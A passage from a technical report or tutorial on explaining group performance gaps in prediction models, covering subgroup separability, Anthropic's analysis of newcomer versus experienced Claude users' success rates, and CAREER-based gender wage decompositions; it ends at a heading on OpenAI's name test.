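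The formula for $T_g$ has a related weakness, however well the model fits. If the inputs nearly determine the group, $1-P(g\mid v)$ is close to zero for almost everyone in that group. For example, if 99 people in group A and only one in group B have degrees, $T_B$ for the model that is 10 points less accurate for group B at each level of education shrinks from −3.2 points to −0.2. This happens because 98% of the weighted population then belongs to group B.

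Pfohl and colleagues chose these weights because they always lie between 0 and 1. Reweighting group A directly to resemble group B would again produce very large weights, because the groups overlap poorly. The bounded weights are conveniently stable, but here they hide that almost nobody in one group is comparable to anyone in the other.

Cai and colleagues use a method that makes the problem easier to see. They weight each person by the probability of belonging to the other group, so the people whose group is hardest to guess count most. In the example with 99 graduates and one, this gives the correct difference of 10 points, but half of each group's weight falls on a single person. That makes the estimate very noisy, which a confidence interval would show. If the groups had no inputs in common, the method would give no estimate for this part of the gap.

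Jones and colleagues measured separability with the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They found AUCs of 0.64 for predicting sex from retinal photographs, 0.94 to 0.95 for race from chest X-rays, and 0.98 to 0.99 for sex from chest X-rays. The two versions of the simulation would have AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.998, so the chest X-ray results fall between them.

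They also tested how separability affects a model trained on faulty labels. In one group, they relabelled a quarter of the people with a disease as healthy. When the AUC for group membership was below 0.9, the faulty labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy, since the model mostly learned one rule for everyone from the larger number of correct labels. When separability was higher, the model learned a different rule for each group, and accuracy generally fell most in the mislabelled group. An auditor who controlled for the whole image would then compare that group's scans almost entirely with each other, so $T_g$ would be close to zero even though bad labels caused the gap.

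This casts some doubt on the income result. The inputs for that task include place of birth, which reveals much about the ethnicity of people born abroad. The only comparable inputs for the insurance task are citizenship and whether the person was born in the United States. Separability could therefore partly explain why inputs seem to account for more of the gaps in income prediction. The small benefit from adding race and ethnicity does not rule this out, because adding them would not help a model that can already infer the group from other inputs. Separability can't be the full explanation, since many Californians in different groups were born in the same place. A controlled evaluation without birthplace would be a useful check.

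### Removing the group signal

One response is to train the model so that nobody can recover the group from its learned representation, the list of numbers into which it compresses an input. Cai and colleagues examined a method of this kind on satellite images, with older and newer images as the two groups. Making the representations harder to tell apart reduced the accuracy lost to differences between them. But the same representation now corresponded to different kinds of land use in the two periods, and the model was no more accurate on the newer images than an ordinary model.

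*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach can create a gap. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the model must predict "yes" for the same share $q$ of each group. If the true shares are $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the model's error rate in each group is at least the distance between $q$ and that group's true share, so the two error rates add up to at least $|\pi_0-\pi_1|$. For White and Hispanic workers in the income task, this minimum is 30 percentage points.

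On Dutch census data, removing the group signal reduced the AUC for the prediction task from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. When the representations had to match only among people with the same true outcome, the AUC was 0.89 and the gap was 0.03. Parikh and colleagues also stress that a recoverable group signal does not by itself explain a performance gap. For example, symptoms may reveal a patient's group simply because the disease is more common in that group.

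Another option is to control for a few chosen variables, since groups that differ in their complete inputs may still overlap in age or disease rates. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) resampled their test images to correct for group differences in size, age and disease rates. This removed only part of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The rest could come from anything else in the images, but the comparison at least involves patients from more than one group.

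### Why a controlled evaluation is not enough

A badly fitted group-blind model can also pass the test, as Pfohl and colleagues warn. Suppose the training data contain few farm workers, and the model predicts poorly for them. If farm workers are more common in group B than in group A, and the predictions for them are equally poor in both groups, controlling for occupation explains the whole gap. Yet the developer could close much of it by collecting more data. The test cannot distinguish errors that a better model would avoid from errors that no model could avoid. Controlling for the model's scores has a similar weakness, because a poor model with serious fairness problems can still be calibrated in every group.

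Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting controlled and disaggregated evaluations together, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose the control variables. The disaggregated figures show which groups get worse predictions, and this matters to the people affected whatever the cause.

In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts which surgical patients will keep using opioids. Fewer than 5% of the patients were Black, yet the model ranked Black patients by risk more accurately than White patients, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.86. When the researchers kept only the White patients who most resembled the Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, depending on how many they matched to each Black patient, and the gap was no longer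 statistically significant.

Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics explain much of the gap. This is generous, because matching removed less than half of it, and discarding most of the White patients made any remaining difference harder to detect. The Black patients varied more in their predicted risk, illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage, which makes people easier to rank. The researchers suspect that some of this variation reflects bias that entered the data before anyone trained a model, for example through unequal access to care.

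## Conversation logs: why experienced Claude users succeed more often

Unlike a census table, a chatbot log doesn't come with labelled variables or correct answers, so someone must label what each conversation is about and judge whether it went well. Anthropic has its chatbot, Claude, do both. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2026 report in the company's Economic Index series, uses these labels to examine why people who have had Claude for longer tend to get better results. The report is probably the closest anyone has come to splitting a group gap on a deployed chatbot.

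The sample is one million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer website, between 5 and 12 February 2026. Experienced users are people who had signed up at least six months earlier, and everyone else counts as a newcomer. The outcome is Claude's yes-or-no rating of whether the conversation succeeded. Unlike race or gender, membership in these groups changes with time, because any newcomer who keeps using Claude eventually becomes an experienced user.

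Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) transcribes the averages for each group, which include these:

| | Newcomers | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| Work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Personal use | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Coursework | 14.1% | 10.8% |
| Years of education needed to understand the prompts | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Directive conversations | 38.1% | 29.4% |
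| Conversations that refine a piece of work step by step | 24.5% | 28.2% |

In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The groups also bring different tasks. The tasks with the longest-standing users include AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for start-ups, while the tasks with the newest users include writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing party food. Anthropic notes that its Super Bowl advertisements had just brought in many first-time users, so the newcomers that week may have been unusually casual. Other definitions of an experienced user gave similar results.

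If only task difficulty mattered, experienced users should succeed less often. The January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which used data from November 2025, gives a success rate of 78% for requests about managing everyday life and 61% for software development. Advanced prompts in general also did slightly worse.

### Three regressions

Anthropic estimated the gap with three sets of controls:

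| Controls | Extra success among experienced users |
|---|---|
| None | About 5 percentage points |
| Task and request cluster | About 3 points |
| Task, request cluster, model, use case and country | About 4 points |

A task here is an entry in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. A request cluster is a group of similar requests, such as those for financial analysis and valuation of specific companies.

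The first estimate is smaller than the 6.4-point difference in the table of averages. The two would match if they covered the same conversations, because a regression without controls gives the difference between two averages. The regressions presumably leave out some conversations because Anthropic applied privacy thresholds to the data. The report's headline figure, a 10% higher success rate, is the 6.4-point difference divided by 66.7.

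The task controls are fixed effects, which give every task its own baseline success rate. Let $S_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ succeeded and $H_i$ be 1 if it came from an experienced user. With one set of task labels, the regression is

$$S_i=\delta H_i+a_{k(i)}+e_i$$

where $a_{k(i)}$ is the baseline for the conversation's task and $e_i$ covers everything else. The baselines absorb whatever makes one task harder than another, so $\delta$ depends only on comparisons between experienced users and newcomers within the same task. A task that only one group brings contributes nothing.

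This $\delta$ is not quite the residual disparity after equalising tasks. It is a weighted average of the gaps within tasks:

$$\delta=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,s_k(1-s_k)\,d_k}{\sum_k n_k\,s_k(1-s_k)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the gap in success within task $k$, $n_k$ is the number of conversations about that task, and $s_k$ is the share of those conversations from experienced users. If newcomers instead had experienced users' mix of tasks, the residual would be $\sum_k p_E(k)\,d_k$, which weights each task by its share of experienced users' conversations.

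An invented example with 1,000 conversations per group shows the difference.

| | Newcomers' success | Experienced users' success | Share of newcomers' conversations | Share of experienced users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 74% | 76% | 80% | 20% |
| Manuscript revision | 64% | 72% | 20% | 80% |

Newcomers succeed in 72% of their conversations and experienced users in 72.8%, a gap of 0.8 points. Within the two tasks, experienced users lead by 2 and 8 points. Fixed effects weight both tasks equally, because each has 1,000 conversations with an 80:20 split, so $\delta$ is 5 points. Giving newcomers the experienced users' task mix lowers their average to 66% and leaves a residual of 6.8 points. Giving experienced users the newcomers' task mix raises their average to 75.2% and leaves a residual of 3.2 points.

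The example also shows that adding a control can widen a gap. Experienced users bring the harder task more often, so most of their advantage appears only when the analyst compares people doing the same task.

In Anthropic's data, the task controls lowered the gap from about 5 points to 3. Experienced users therefore seem to favour tasks that Claude handles well, even though their prompts are more advanced. But some of the drop could come from how the estimate weights tasks. The factor $s_k(1-s_k)$ is 0.25 for an evenly split task and about 0.01 for one where 99% of conversations come from the same group, so the estimate mostly describes tasks that both groups bring. The drop therefore doesn't show that equalising tasks would remove exactly two-fifths of the gap. Success rates by task and group would be enough to calculate both residuals.

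The rise from 3 points to 4 must come from controlling for model, use case or country, but Anthropic added all three controls at once. Use case is a plausible candidate. If work conversations succeeded 17 points less often than personal ones, as software did compared with everyday life in January, the 7-point difference in work use would hide about 1.2 points of the gap. But the task controls should already capture much of that, so model or country probably matters too. Anthropic also rules out language as an explanation, but the note to its figure lists only model, use case and country, and country is an imperfect substitute for language.

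Controlling for the model also matters because a chatbot is the same function for everyone only if everyone uses the same model. Claude.ai offers several models, and paid accounts have access to all of them. Without this control, a gap could arise because experienced users choose, or pay for, a more capable model.

### What the remaining 4 points could be

Anthropic favours the explanation that people learn to use Claude well. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* quotes Peter McCrory, one of the report's lead authors, who contrasts people who treat Claude like a search bar with those who have outgrown that habit. The regressions leave out this kind of skill, which is a feature of the input. For example, two people can ask for the same valuation of the same company, but only one attaches the accounts and states which method to use. The effect of that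 difference ends up in the residual, as the effect of unlabelled wording did in the earlier topic-and-wording example.

The figures on directive and step-by-step conversations fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the style of a conversation depends partly on Claude's replies. A conversation can end after a good enough first reply and look directive, while a persistent user keeps going after a poor one. Controlling for style would therefore not isolate skill.

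The same 4-point gap could appear even if nobody learned anything. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and people who found Claude disappointing may have left before they could count as experienced users. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, and neither half ever improves. Newcomers then average 67.5%. If half of the less successful people leave within six months, those who remain average 71.7%, about 4 points higher, assuming everyone has the same number of conversations. Controlling for task would not remove this gap if everyone brings the same tasks.

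Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and says its regressions exclude only simple versions of them, such as experienced users bringing different kinds of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* also mentions both, but still describes getting good results as a skill that improves with practice. To test whether practice improves results, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first week, including those who quit. They would also need to compare these people with new users at each date, because Claude itself improves over time.

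None of this is evidence that Claude treats newcomers differently. To do that, the model would need some signal of how long a person has had an account, and a residual can't show whether it responds to one. Claude.ai's memory feature is a more ordinary way for the same words to get a better reply, since an older account may hold more stored information about its owner. That information is part of the input even though it isn't in the prompt. A paired-prompt test that sends the same request from a new account and an old one could measure the effect.

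### What a request cluster absorbs

Some of the clusters are very broad, although Anthropic says it compares users within "the same narrowly defined task". In the January data, Appel and colleagues count 147,984 conversations, about 15% of the sample, in the software development cluster, which they place at the most detailed level. They also warn that "debugging" can mean fixing a small error or reorganising a whole codebase. If experienced users bring the larger jobs, the comparison understates their advantage. But they may instead have learned to bring only jobs that Claude can finish, in which case some of their apparent skill at prompting comes from their choice of tasks.

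Controlling for clusters can also remove too much of the gap. Claude assigns the cluster labels by reading what people write, so the label depends partly on how well they express themselves. If a newcomer asks whether a company is "doing OK", Claude may label the conversation as general business, while an experienced user with the same need may ask for a valuation and get the finance label. Controlling for the cluster would then attribute to the task a benefit that came from the wording, so some of the 2 points that disappear with the task controls could be due to prompting skill.

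Smaller clusters would reduce the first problem but might worsen the second, because a very detailed description of a request contains more of the user's style. They would also leave fewer tasks that the two groups share. Privacy also limits how small the clusters can be. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) kept only clusters with at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts.

### When Claude grades its own conversations

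The outcome is less reliable than a wage or a census record because Claude judges from a transcript whether Claude succeeded, and it cannot see whether the code ran or the advice worked. Anthropic checked these grades against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had given feedback. Such users are unlikely to be typical. Asking Claude a simple question about success produced grades closer to the researcher's than asking a more elaborate one. Anthropic calls its measures directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact.

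Whether grading errors matter for the gap depends on whether they are equally common in both groups. Suppose Claude passes a share $a$ of the conversations that truly succeeded and a share $b$ of those that truly failed. If these shares are the same for both groups, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(a-b)\times\text{true gap}$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, a measured gap of 4 points would mean a true gap of 5.7. Errors of this kind make the estimate too small.

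If Claude's grading errors differ between the groups, they can create an apparent gap in success where none exists. Suppose both groups actually succeed 70% of the time, and Claude recognises every success. If it also grades a third of experienced users' failures as successes, but only a fifth of newcomers', experienced users will appear to succeed 80% of the time and newcomers 76%. This could happen if experienced users write more polished prompts, which make the exchange read as competent even when the answer is wrong. The bias could also favour newcomers, since experienced users may be quicker to point out Claude's mistakes, which gives the grader more evidence of failure.

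Fixed effects do not correct for this, because the grader can be more lenient towards one group within every task. Human graders would need to check a sample from each group and estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. A small check of average accuracy is not enough when the result is only 4 points.

### Prompts and responses at the same reading level

For the January edition, Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each response. The correlation between the average levels of prompts and responses was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Anthropic concludes that how people prompt Claude "determines how effective it can be".

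That claim is too strong. The correlation shows that countries with more advanced prompts also receive more advanced responses, as one would expect from a model that adapts to its users. It does not show how much the model adapts, because it would be equally high if responses became only half a year more advanced for each additional year in the prompts. The March averages are more informative, because they show that experienced users' prompts are 0.8 years more advanced than newcomers' and the responses to them are 0.7 years more advanced, which is almost the same difference.

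The topics users ask about could explain much of this pattern. A question about organic chemistry tends to have an advanced prompt and an advanced response, however the user words it. The same model also rated both texts, so if it overrates certain subjects or languages, that would affect both ratings. Country averages cannot separate these explanations from the effect of wording. A more direct test would be to rewrite prompts at a different reading level while keeping the request the same.

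A response written at a higher reading level is also not necessarily better. Across countries, success was lower where prompts were more advanced, possibly because people there attempt harder tasks. Across US states, the relationship was positive, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for other measures. Someone who asks a plainly worded question may want a plain answer, so the gap in reading level means worse service only if some people would have preferred a more advanced response.

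### Later data

The next edition of the Index, which uses data from spring 2026, reports a correlation of 0.87 between the reading levels of prompts and responses. Responses are now about one year of education above the prompts, whereas both averaged 12.2 years in the January edition. The difference is 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.7 for apps and websites, but close to zero for blog posts and academic papers, where the prompt often contains a draft. This supports the suspicion that the type of request accounts for some of the original correlation.

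That edition does not re-estimate the success gap between newcomers and experienced users. It also samples continuously instead of for a single week, and combines chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks, so a new estimate would not be directly comparable with the old one. Anthropic last updated the Index's public dashboard on 26 June 2026, and the March figures appear to be its latest on this gap.

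Anthropic linked the spring usage of about 9,700 people, only 12% of them women, to their answers to a survey that asked their gender. Among people in similar occupations, the share of automated sessions, in which Claude does the task with little input from the user, was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, and women tended to work with Claude more iteratively. In March, experienced users differed from newcomers in much the same way. If working iteratively raises success, women should succeed more often than men on the same tasks. Anthropic could check this by adding its success measure to the linked data.

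## Career histories and the gender wage gap: a learned representation as the mediator

Some request clusters in the Claude logs were so broad that they hid differences between tasks. Economists who study the gender wage gap have a similar problem with careers. They usually summarise a career by years of experience and current occupation, which treats a manager who used to be an engineer like one who used to be a secretary. But they can't estimate a separate average wage for every possible career, because 330 occupations allow about 36 million three-year careers, far more than any survey could cover.

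*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) uses a neural network to compress each career history into 64 numbers. This learned representation serves as the mediator, alongside the usual hand-picked variables.

### CAREER and the survey data

The network, CAREER, is a foundation model, which means that researchers first train it on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, or adapt it, for a narrower task. In *CAREER*, Vafa, Palikot and colleagues (2022) built it as a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, but it predicts the next job in a career instead of the next word in a text. They trained it on 23.7 million American résumés from Zippia, a career-planning company. CAREER first predicts whether a person will change jobs in the next year and, if so, which job they will take.

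The résumés do not record wages or gender. They also include too many graduates and too few manual workers, and Vafa, Palikot and colleagues warn that the resulting biases may remain after fine-tuning.

The wages come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a nationally representative survey that has followed American families since 1968. Vafa and colleagues use 19 rounds from 1990 to 2019, with about 91,000 observations of employees aged 25 to 64. Each career is a list of occupations by year, with extra codes for activities such as unemployment, study and homemaking.

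Write $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ for the average log wages of men and women with career $x$, and $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ for the shares of men and women with that career. The gap then splits as follows:

$$\bar Y_0-\bar Y_1=\underbrace{\sum_x f_0(x)\,[p_0(x)-p_1(x)]}_{\text{explained by careers}}+\underbrace{\sum_x [f_0(x)-f_1(x)]\,p_1(x)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

The unexplained part compares women's wages with those of men who had the same careers. The split uses men's wage function as the reference, and using women's instead could change it, as it did in the hospital data. *Decomposing Changes in the Gender Wage Gap over Worker Careers* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, repeats the usual caution that the unexplained part is not a direct measure of discrimination.

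### What a representation leaves out

In this invented company, everyone is a manager, and men and women differ in what they did before.

| Previous job | Men's average wage | Women's average wage | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $50 | $48 | 80% | 20% |
| Bookkeeper | $40 | $38 | 20% | 80% |

Men average $48 and women $40, a gap of $8. If women earned what men with the same background earn, they would average 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = $42. So $6 of the gap is explained and the other $2 is unexplained. But if the representation records only that everyone is a manager, men and women appear to have identical careers, and the whole $8 becomes unexplained.

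This error is called omitted variable bias. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the representation of career $x$, and let $r(x)=p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ measure how common the career is among women relative to men. The bias in the explained part is

$$E_0\big[\big(f_0(X)-f_0(\lambda(X))\big)\big(r(X)-r(\lambda(X))\big)\big]$$

where $E_0$ is an average over men, and $f_0(\lambda(X))$ and $r(\lambda(X))$ are the values of $f_0$ and $r$ that the representation alone would predict. The first bracket is what the representation discards about wages, and the second is what it discards about gender. Bias arises when the two are correlated. In the invented company, $r$ is 0.25 for former engineers and 4 for former bookkeepers, and the formula gives −6, which is exactly the missing $6. The unexplained part is too large by the same amount. (The formula in the main text of the 2024 paper has the wrong sign, but the derivation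 in its appendix is correct.)

The bias is zero if the representation keeps everything that predicts men's wages, or everything that predicts gender. It is also zero if the discarded information about wages is unrelated to the discarded information about gender.

A representation can predict wages fairly well and still split the gap wrongly. Suppose half the managers of each gender and background have held their post for over ten years, and they earn $20 more than the others. Length of service then accounts for 86% of the variation in men's wages, and previous job for the other 14%. A network trained to predict wages, with room for just one feature, will keep length of service. Its predictions will be fairly good, but it will explain none of the gap, because men and women have the same length of service. A representation that kept only the previous job would predict wages badly but split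 the gap correctly.

Small errors in predicted wages can matter too. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias is at most the typical size of the discarded wage information multiplied by the typical size of the discarded group information. If careers separate men and women sharply, $r$ is very large for some careers, so the bound allows considerable bias even when wage predictions are nearly correct.

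### Three methods of debiased fine-tuning

Nobody can calculate the bias exactly, because that would require the true average wage for every full career. Vafa and colleagues instead change what the network learns to predict during fine-tuning. The standard method minimises only the error in predicted wages. Their first alternative, multi-task fine-tuning, minimises a combined error:

$$\text{wage error}+\beta\times\text{gender error}$$

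Training then favours keeping features of a career that predict gender, even if they add little to the network's wage predictions. The paper uses $\beta = 1$.

Projection fine-tuning avoids choosing $\beta$ by minimising the two errors in turn. The network trains on wages until it stops improving, then on gender, then on wages again. Training ended there because the error grew in later rounds.

Difference-based fine-tuning targets the pay difference between men and women with the same career. It starts by estimating $m(x)$, the average wage of everyone with career $x$, and $e(x)$, the probability that someone with that career is a woman. It then fits a new representation and a function $\tau$ to minimise

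$$E\big\{\big[(Y-m(X))-(A-e(X))\,\tau(\lambda(X))\big]^2\big\}$$

where $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have a certain career, and the men earn $26 and the women $24. Then $m$ is 25 and $e$ is 0.5. Each woman earns $1 less than average, each man earns $1 more, and a $\tau$ of −2 fits both exactly. This is women's pay minus men's. The method should work best when the pay difference follows a simpler pattern than pay itself.

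Vafa and colleagues also prove conditions under which the estimate approaches the true unexplained gap at the usual statistical rate. The representation must be detailed enough for the bias to vanish as the data grow, but compact enough that survey data are sufficient to estimate how wages and gender depend on it.

### Tests with a known gap

To test the methods, they needed data in which the true size of the unexplained gap was known. They took real career histories from the survey, compressed them with a transformer at least ten times as large as the one under test, and generated artificial genders and wages from the result. They then varied the true gap, the amount of noise, and the share of features that influenced both gender and wages, which gave 27 settings with ten datasets each.

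When the same features determined gender and wages, all three methods came closer to the true gap than standard fine-tuning, and the projection and difference-based methods came closest. When gender and wages depended on separate features, multi-task fine-tuning did worse than standard fine-tuning in four of nine settings, presumably because there was little bias to remove. An ordinary regression did worse than standard fine-tuning in all 27 settings.

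These tests somewhat favour the method, because everything that connects gender to wages in the artificial data is present in the career history. This is unlikely to be true of real workers.

### How much of the gap careers explain

The next table shows how well each model predicted wages and gender for people outside its training data. A score of 1 is perfect.

| | Wages | Gender |
|---|---|---|
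| Regression with 21 occupation groups | 0.428 | 0.137 |
| Regression with 330 further occupations (LASSO) | 0.455 | 0.314 |
| CAREER, current job only | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| CAREER without the résumés | 0.462 | 0.424 |
| CAREER, standard fine-tuning | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| CAREER, multi-task fine-tuning | 0.468 | 0.514 |
| CAREER, projection fine-tuning | 0.503 | 0.513 |

CAREER did no better than LASSO, a form of regression that drops variables of little predictive value, when it used only the current job, so its advantage comes from earlier jobs. That advantage also depends on training on the résumés, since training on the survey alone gave a wage score of only 0.462. A gender score of 0.51 means the model typically gives a person's actual gender a probability of about 71%, compared with 55% for the simplest regression.

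The wage ratios below compare women with men who have the same characteristics. The last column is calculated from the ratios, using log wages.

| Adjustment | Women's wages as a share of men's | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 0% |
| Regression with the usual summaries | 88.6% | 53% |
| Projection fine-tuning | 90.4% | 60% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 90.7% | 62% |
| Difference-based fine-tuning | 93.4% | 73% |

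Full career histories explain more of the gap than the usual summaries, whichever method is used to fit the representation. Multi-task fine-tuning explains slightly more of the gap than projection fine-tuning, although it predicts wages less well. So in real data too, better wage predictions need not mean that more of the gap is explained.

However, the result depends heavily on the method. The unexplained gap is 0.121 log points with the regression, 0.101 with projection fine-tuning and 0.068 with difference-based fine-tuning. The two debiased estimates therefore differ more from each other than the projection estimate does from the regression estimate.

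Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based result because it scored best on a check with held-out data. But the check uses the same formula that difference-based training minimises, which may give that method an advantage. Its lead over projection fine-tuning was also not statistically significant. The standard errors, about 0.1 percentage points, are too small because they leave out the variation from retraining the networks. A range of 60% to 73% is probably a better summary than any single figure. The comparison of wage ratios has no entry for standard fine-tuning, so it does not show how much the debiasing changed the estimate.

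### Which parts of a career mattered

Career history explained almost none of the gap among workers aged 25 to 34, and more of it among older workers. The 2023 paper shows how this pattern can develop. Among people first observed at ages 25 to 35, the gap widened by 0.049 log points over 12 years, and changes in career history accounted for 0.037 of that. Women moved into lower-paying careers than men with similar starting points. Among people first observed at ages 40 to 50, the gap narrowed.

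To find patterns that the usual summaries miss, Vafa and colleagues sorted the careers within each broad occupation into 15 clusters of similar representations, then looked for the clusters that most improved a regression's wage predictions. Many of these were clusters of managers. One, mostly former secretaries and bookkeepers, was 79% female. Another, with many former computer scientists and engineering technicians, was 18% female and better paid than other managers. Its members may have different skills, or they may do a different job that the survey doesn't record, since it has no occupation code for engineering managers. A third cluster, primary school teachers who had often worked in child care, was 80% female.

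These examples are plausible, but they account for little of the network's advantage over the regression. Adding the 15 most useful clusters raised the regression's wage score from about 0.455 to 0.457, while CAREER reached 0.515. The representation can therefore show that careers explain much of the gap, but not which features of them matter most. A policymaker deciding what to change would learn much less from it than from a mediator such as test scores or years of schooling.

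### More detail, less overlap

In the invented company, the representation has to keep the previous job because that job predicts both wages and gender. A representation that splits the gap correctly must therefore contain some information about gender whenever men and women differ in the careers that affect pay. But the better the representation predicts gender, the fewer comparable men and women remain, which is the problem of subgroup separability again.

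D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe this as a tension between the two conditions for a causal estimate. Researchers add variables to rule out unmeasured common causes, but each addition may also bring them closer to predicting the group perfectly. Suppose the best possible classifier identifies the group with accuracy $a$, and an analyst keeps only people whose probability of belonging to each group is at least $\eta$. The share kept is then at most $(1-a)/\eta$. With 99% accuracy and a minimum probability of 5%, the analyst must drop at least four-fifths of the sample.

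To restrict their sample in this way, Vafa and colleagues use CAREER to predict each person's gender and remove people for whom the prediction is nearly certain.

| Predicted probability of being a woman | Observations | Unadjusted ratio | Ratio after regression | Ratio after difference-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 91,568 | 77.1% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% to 99% | 77,098 | 77.5% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
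| 2.5% to 97.5% | 64,282 | 78.1% | 88.4% | 93.4% |
| 5% to 95% | 53,618 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 93.4% |

The main results use the 1% limit, which removes 16% of the observations. The 5% limit removes 41%, yet the estimate barely changes. This stability is reassuring, but each row describes a different population, with fewer people from almost entirely male or female careers as the limit rises. The first row covers everyone, but it relies on the network to extrapolate what men would earn in careers that hardly any men have. The predicted probabilities also come from a representation, so if it misses a difference between men's and women's careers, the restriction will miss any resulting lack of overlap.

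Estimates from other wage data are less stable. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2025), in *Labor market sorting and the gender pay gap revisited*, studied more than a million private-sector employees in Switzerland. In some occupation groups, up to 28% of women and 58% of men had no counterpart of the other gender with broadly similar characteristics. Restricting the sample to comparable people lowered estimates of the unexplained gap by up to 39%.

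An analyst can reduce the tension by dropping features that predict gender but not pay. In the invented company, reweighting the men to resemble the women gives each former bookkeeper 16 times the weight of a former engineer, so 1,000 men provide about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones. Now suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men once worked in child care, and that this is unrelated to their pay or their previous job. If the representation also records child care work, the explained part is still $6, but the 1,000 men provide only about as much information as 95 equally weighted ones.

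Clivio and colleagues prove in general that a representation never has worse overlap than the full data, and that overlap improves more the less the representation reveals about the group. In a simplified model with normally distributed variables, they compare a family of representations that cause no bias, and the one with the best overlap keeps only what predicts the outcome. Multi-task and projection fine-tuning are weak in this respect because they reward the network for predicting gender even from features that are irrelevant to pay. But a representation based only on predictors of pay depends on a correct wage model, and additional information about gender offers some protection if that model is wrong.

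*Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) examines a reference wage that avoids the overlap problem. The reference wage for each career is the average wage of all the men and women who have that career, so it needs neither extreme weights nor extrapolation. But irrelevant information about gender in the representation can shrink the unexplained part of the gap. If the representation identified everyone's gender perfectly, each person's reference wage would be the wage for their own gender, and none of the gap would be unexplained even if women earned less than men in every job.

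### Measuring a gap and producing one

The analyst chooses CAREER's representation to measure an existing gap. Employers did not use it to set the wages in the survey, so the gender signal in it did not affect anyone's pay. A deployed model, however, computes its output from its internal representation, so a group signal there can change how the model treats people. Equalising a hiring tool's final representation would also leave no residual, because the tool's score depends on nothing else. Equalising whole prompts likewise explained the entire gap in a chatbot's replies.

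To explain a gap in chatbot replies, an analyst could instead build a separate representation of users' prompts, as Vafa and colleagues did for careers. The bias formula is then simpler to interpret, because adjusting for the full input would leave no unexplained gap. Any gap that remains after adjusting for the representation must therefore be omitted variable bias, apart from estimation error.

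Overlap is a particular problem with text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) gives the example of politeness. The full text determines whether a message is polite, so the probability that it is polite given its text is always 0 or 1, and no polite message has an impolite counterpart with the same text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) finds that adding redundant features quickly increases the share of cases with extreme probabilities. If a dialect or a name identifies a chatbot user's group, the full prompt leaves no overlap either. A compressed representation can restore overlap only by discarding some of the information that identifies the group, and the chatbot may be responding to that information.

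## Chatbot advice: changing who the user seems to be while the request stays the same

An analyst who can query a chatbot can get around this lack of overlap with a paired-prompt test. The analyst sends the same request twice, changing only the group signal, such as the user's name, and so doesn't need to search the logs for users from different groups who happened to send the same text. Any consistent difference between the replies is an effect of that signal.

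Write $r$ for the request and $s$ for the signal, so that $f(r,s)$ is the average score of the reply. If everyone in a group carries that group's signal, the group gap is

$$\underbrace{\sum_r [f(r,s_A)-f(r,s_B)]\,p_B(r)}_{\text{same requests, different signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_r f(r,s_A)\,[p_A(r)-p_B(r)]}_{\text{same signal, different requests}}$$

A paired-prompt test estimates only the part that comes from the signal. In this invented example, the signal is a name.

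| | Score with a group A name | Score with a group B name | Share of group A's requests | Share of group B's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | 85 | 83 | 70% | 30% |
| Health questions | 70 | 64 | 30% | 70% |

Group A's replies average 80.5 and group B's 69.7, a gap of 10.8 points. Swapping the names changes the score by an average of 4.8 points on group B's requests and 3.2 on group A's. The remaining 6 or 7.6 points arise because group B asks more health questions, which this chatbot answers less well whoever asks. Paired-prompt tests cannot detect that part of the gap, or any gap that arises because the groups word the same question differently.

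The 3.2 points are also the residual disparity, the gap that would remain if group B sent group A's mix of requests. The signal is the only input feature left out here, so this residual measures different treatment, unlike most residuals for a group-blind model.

### OpenAI's test with users' names

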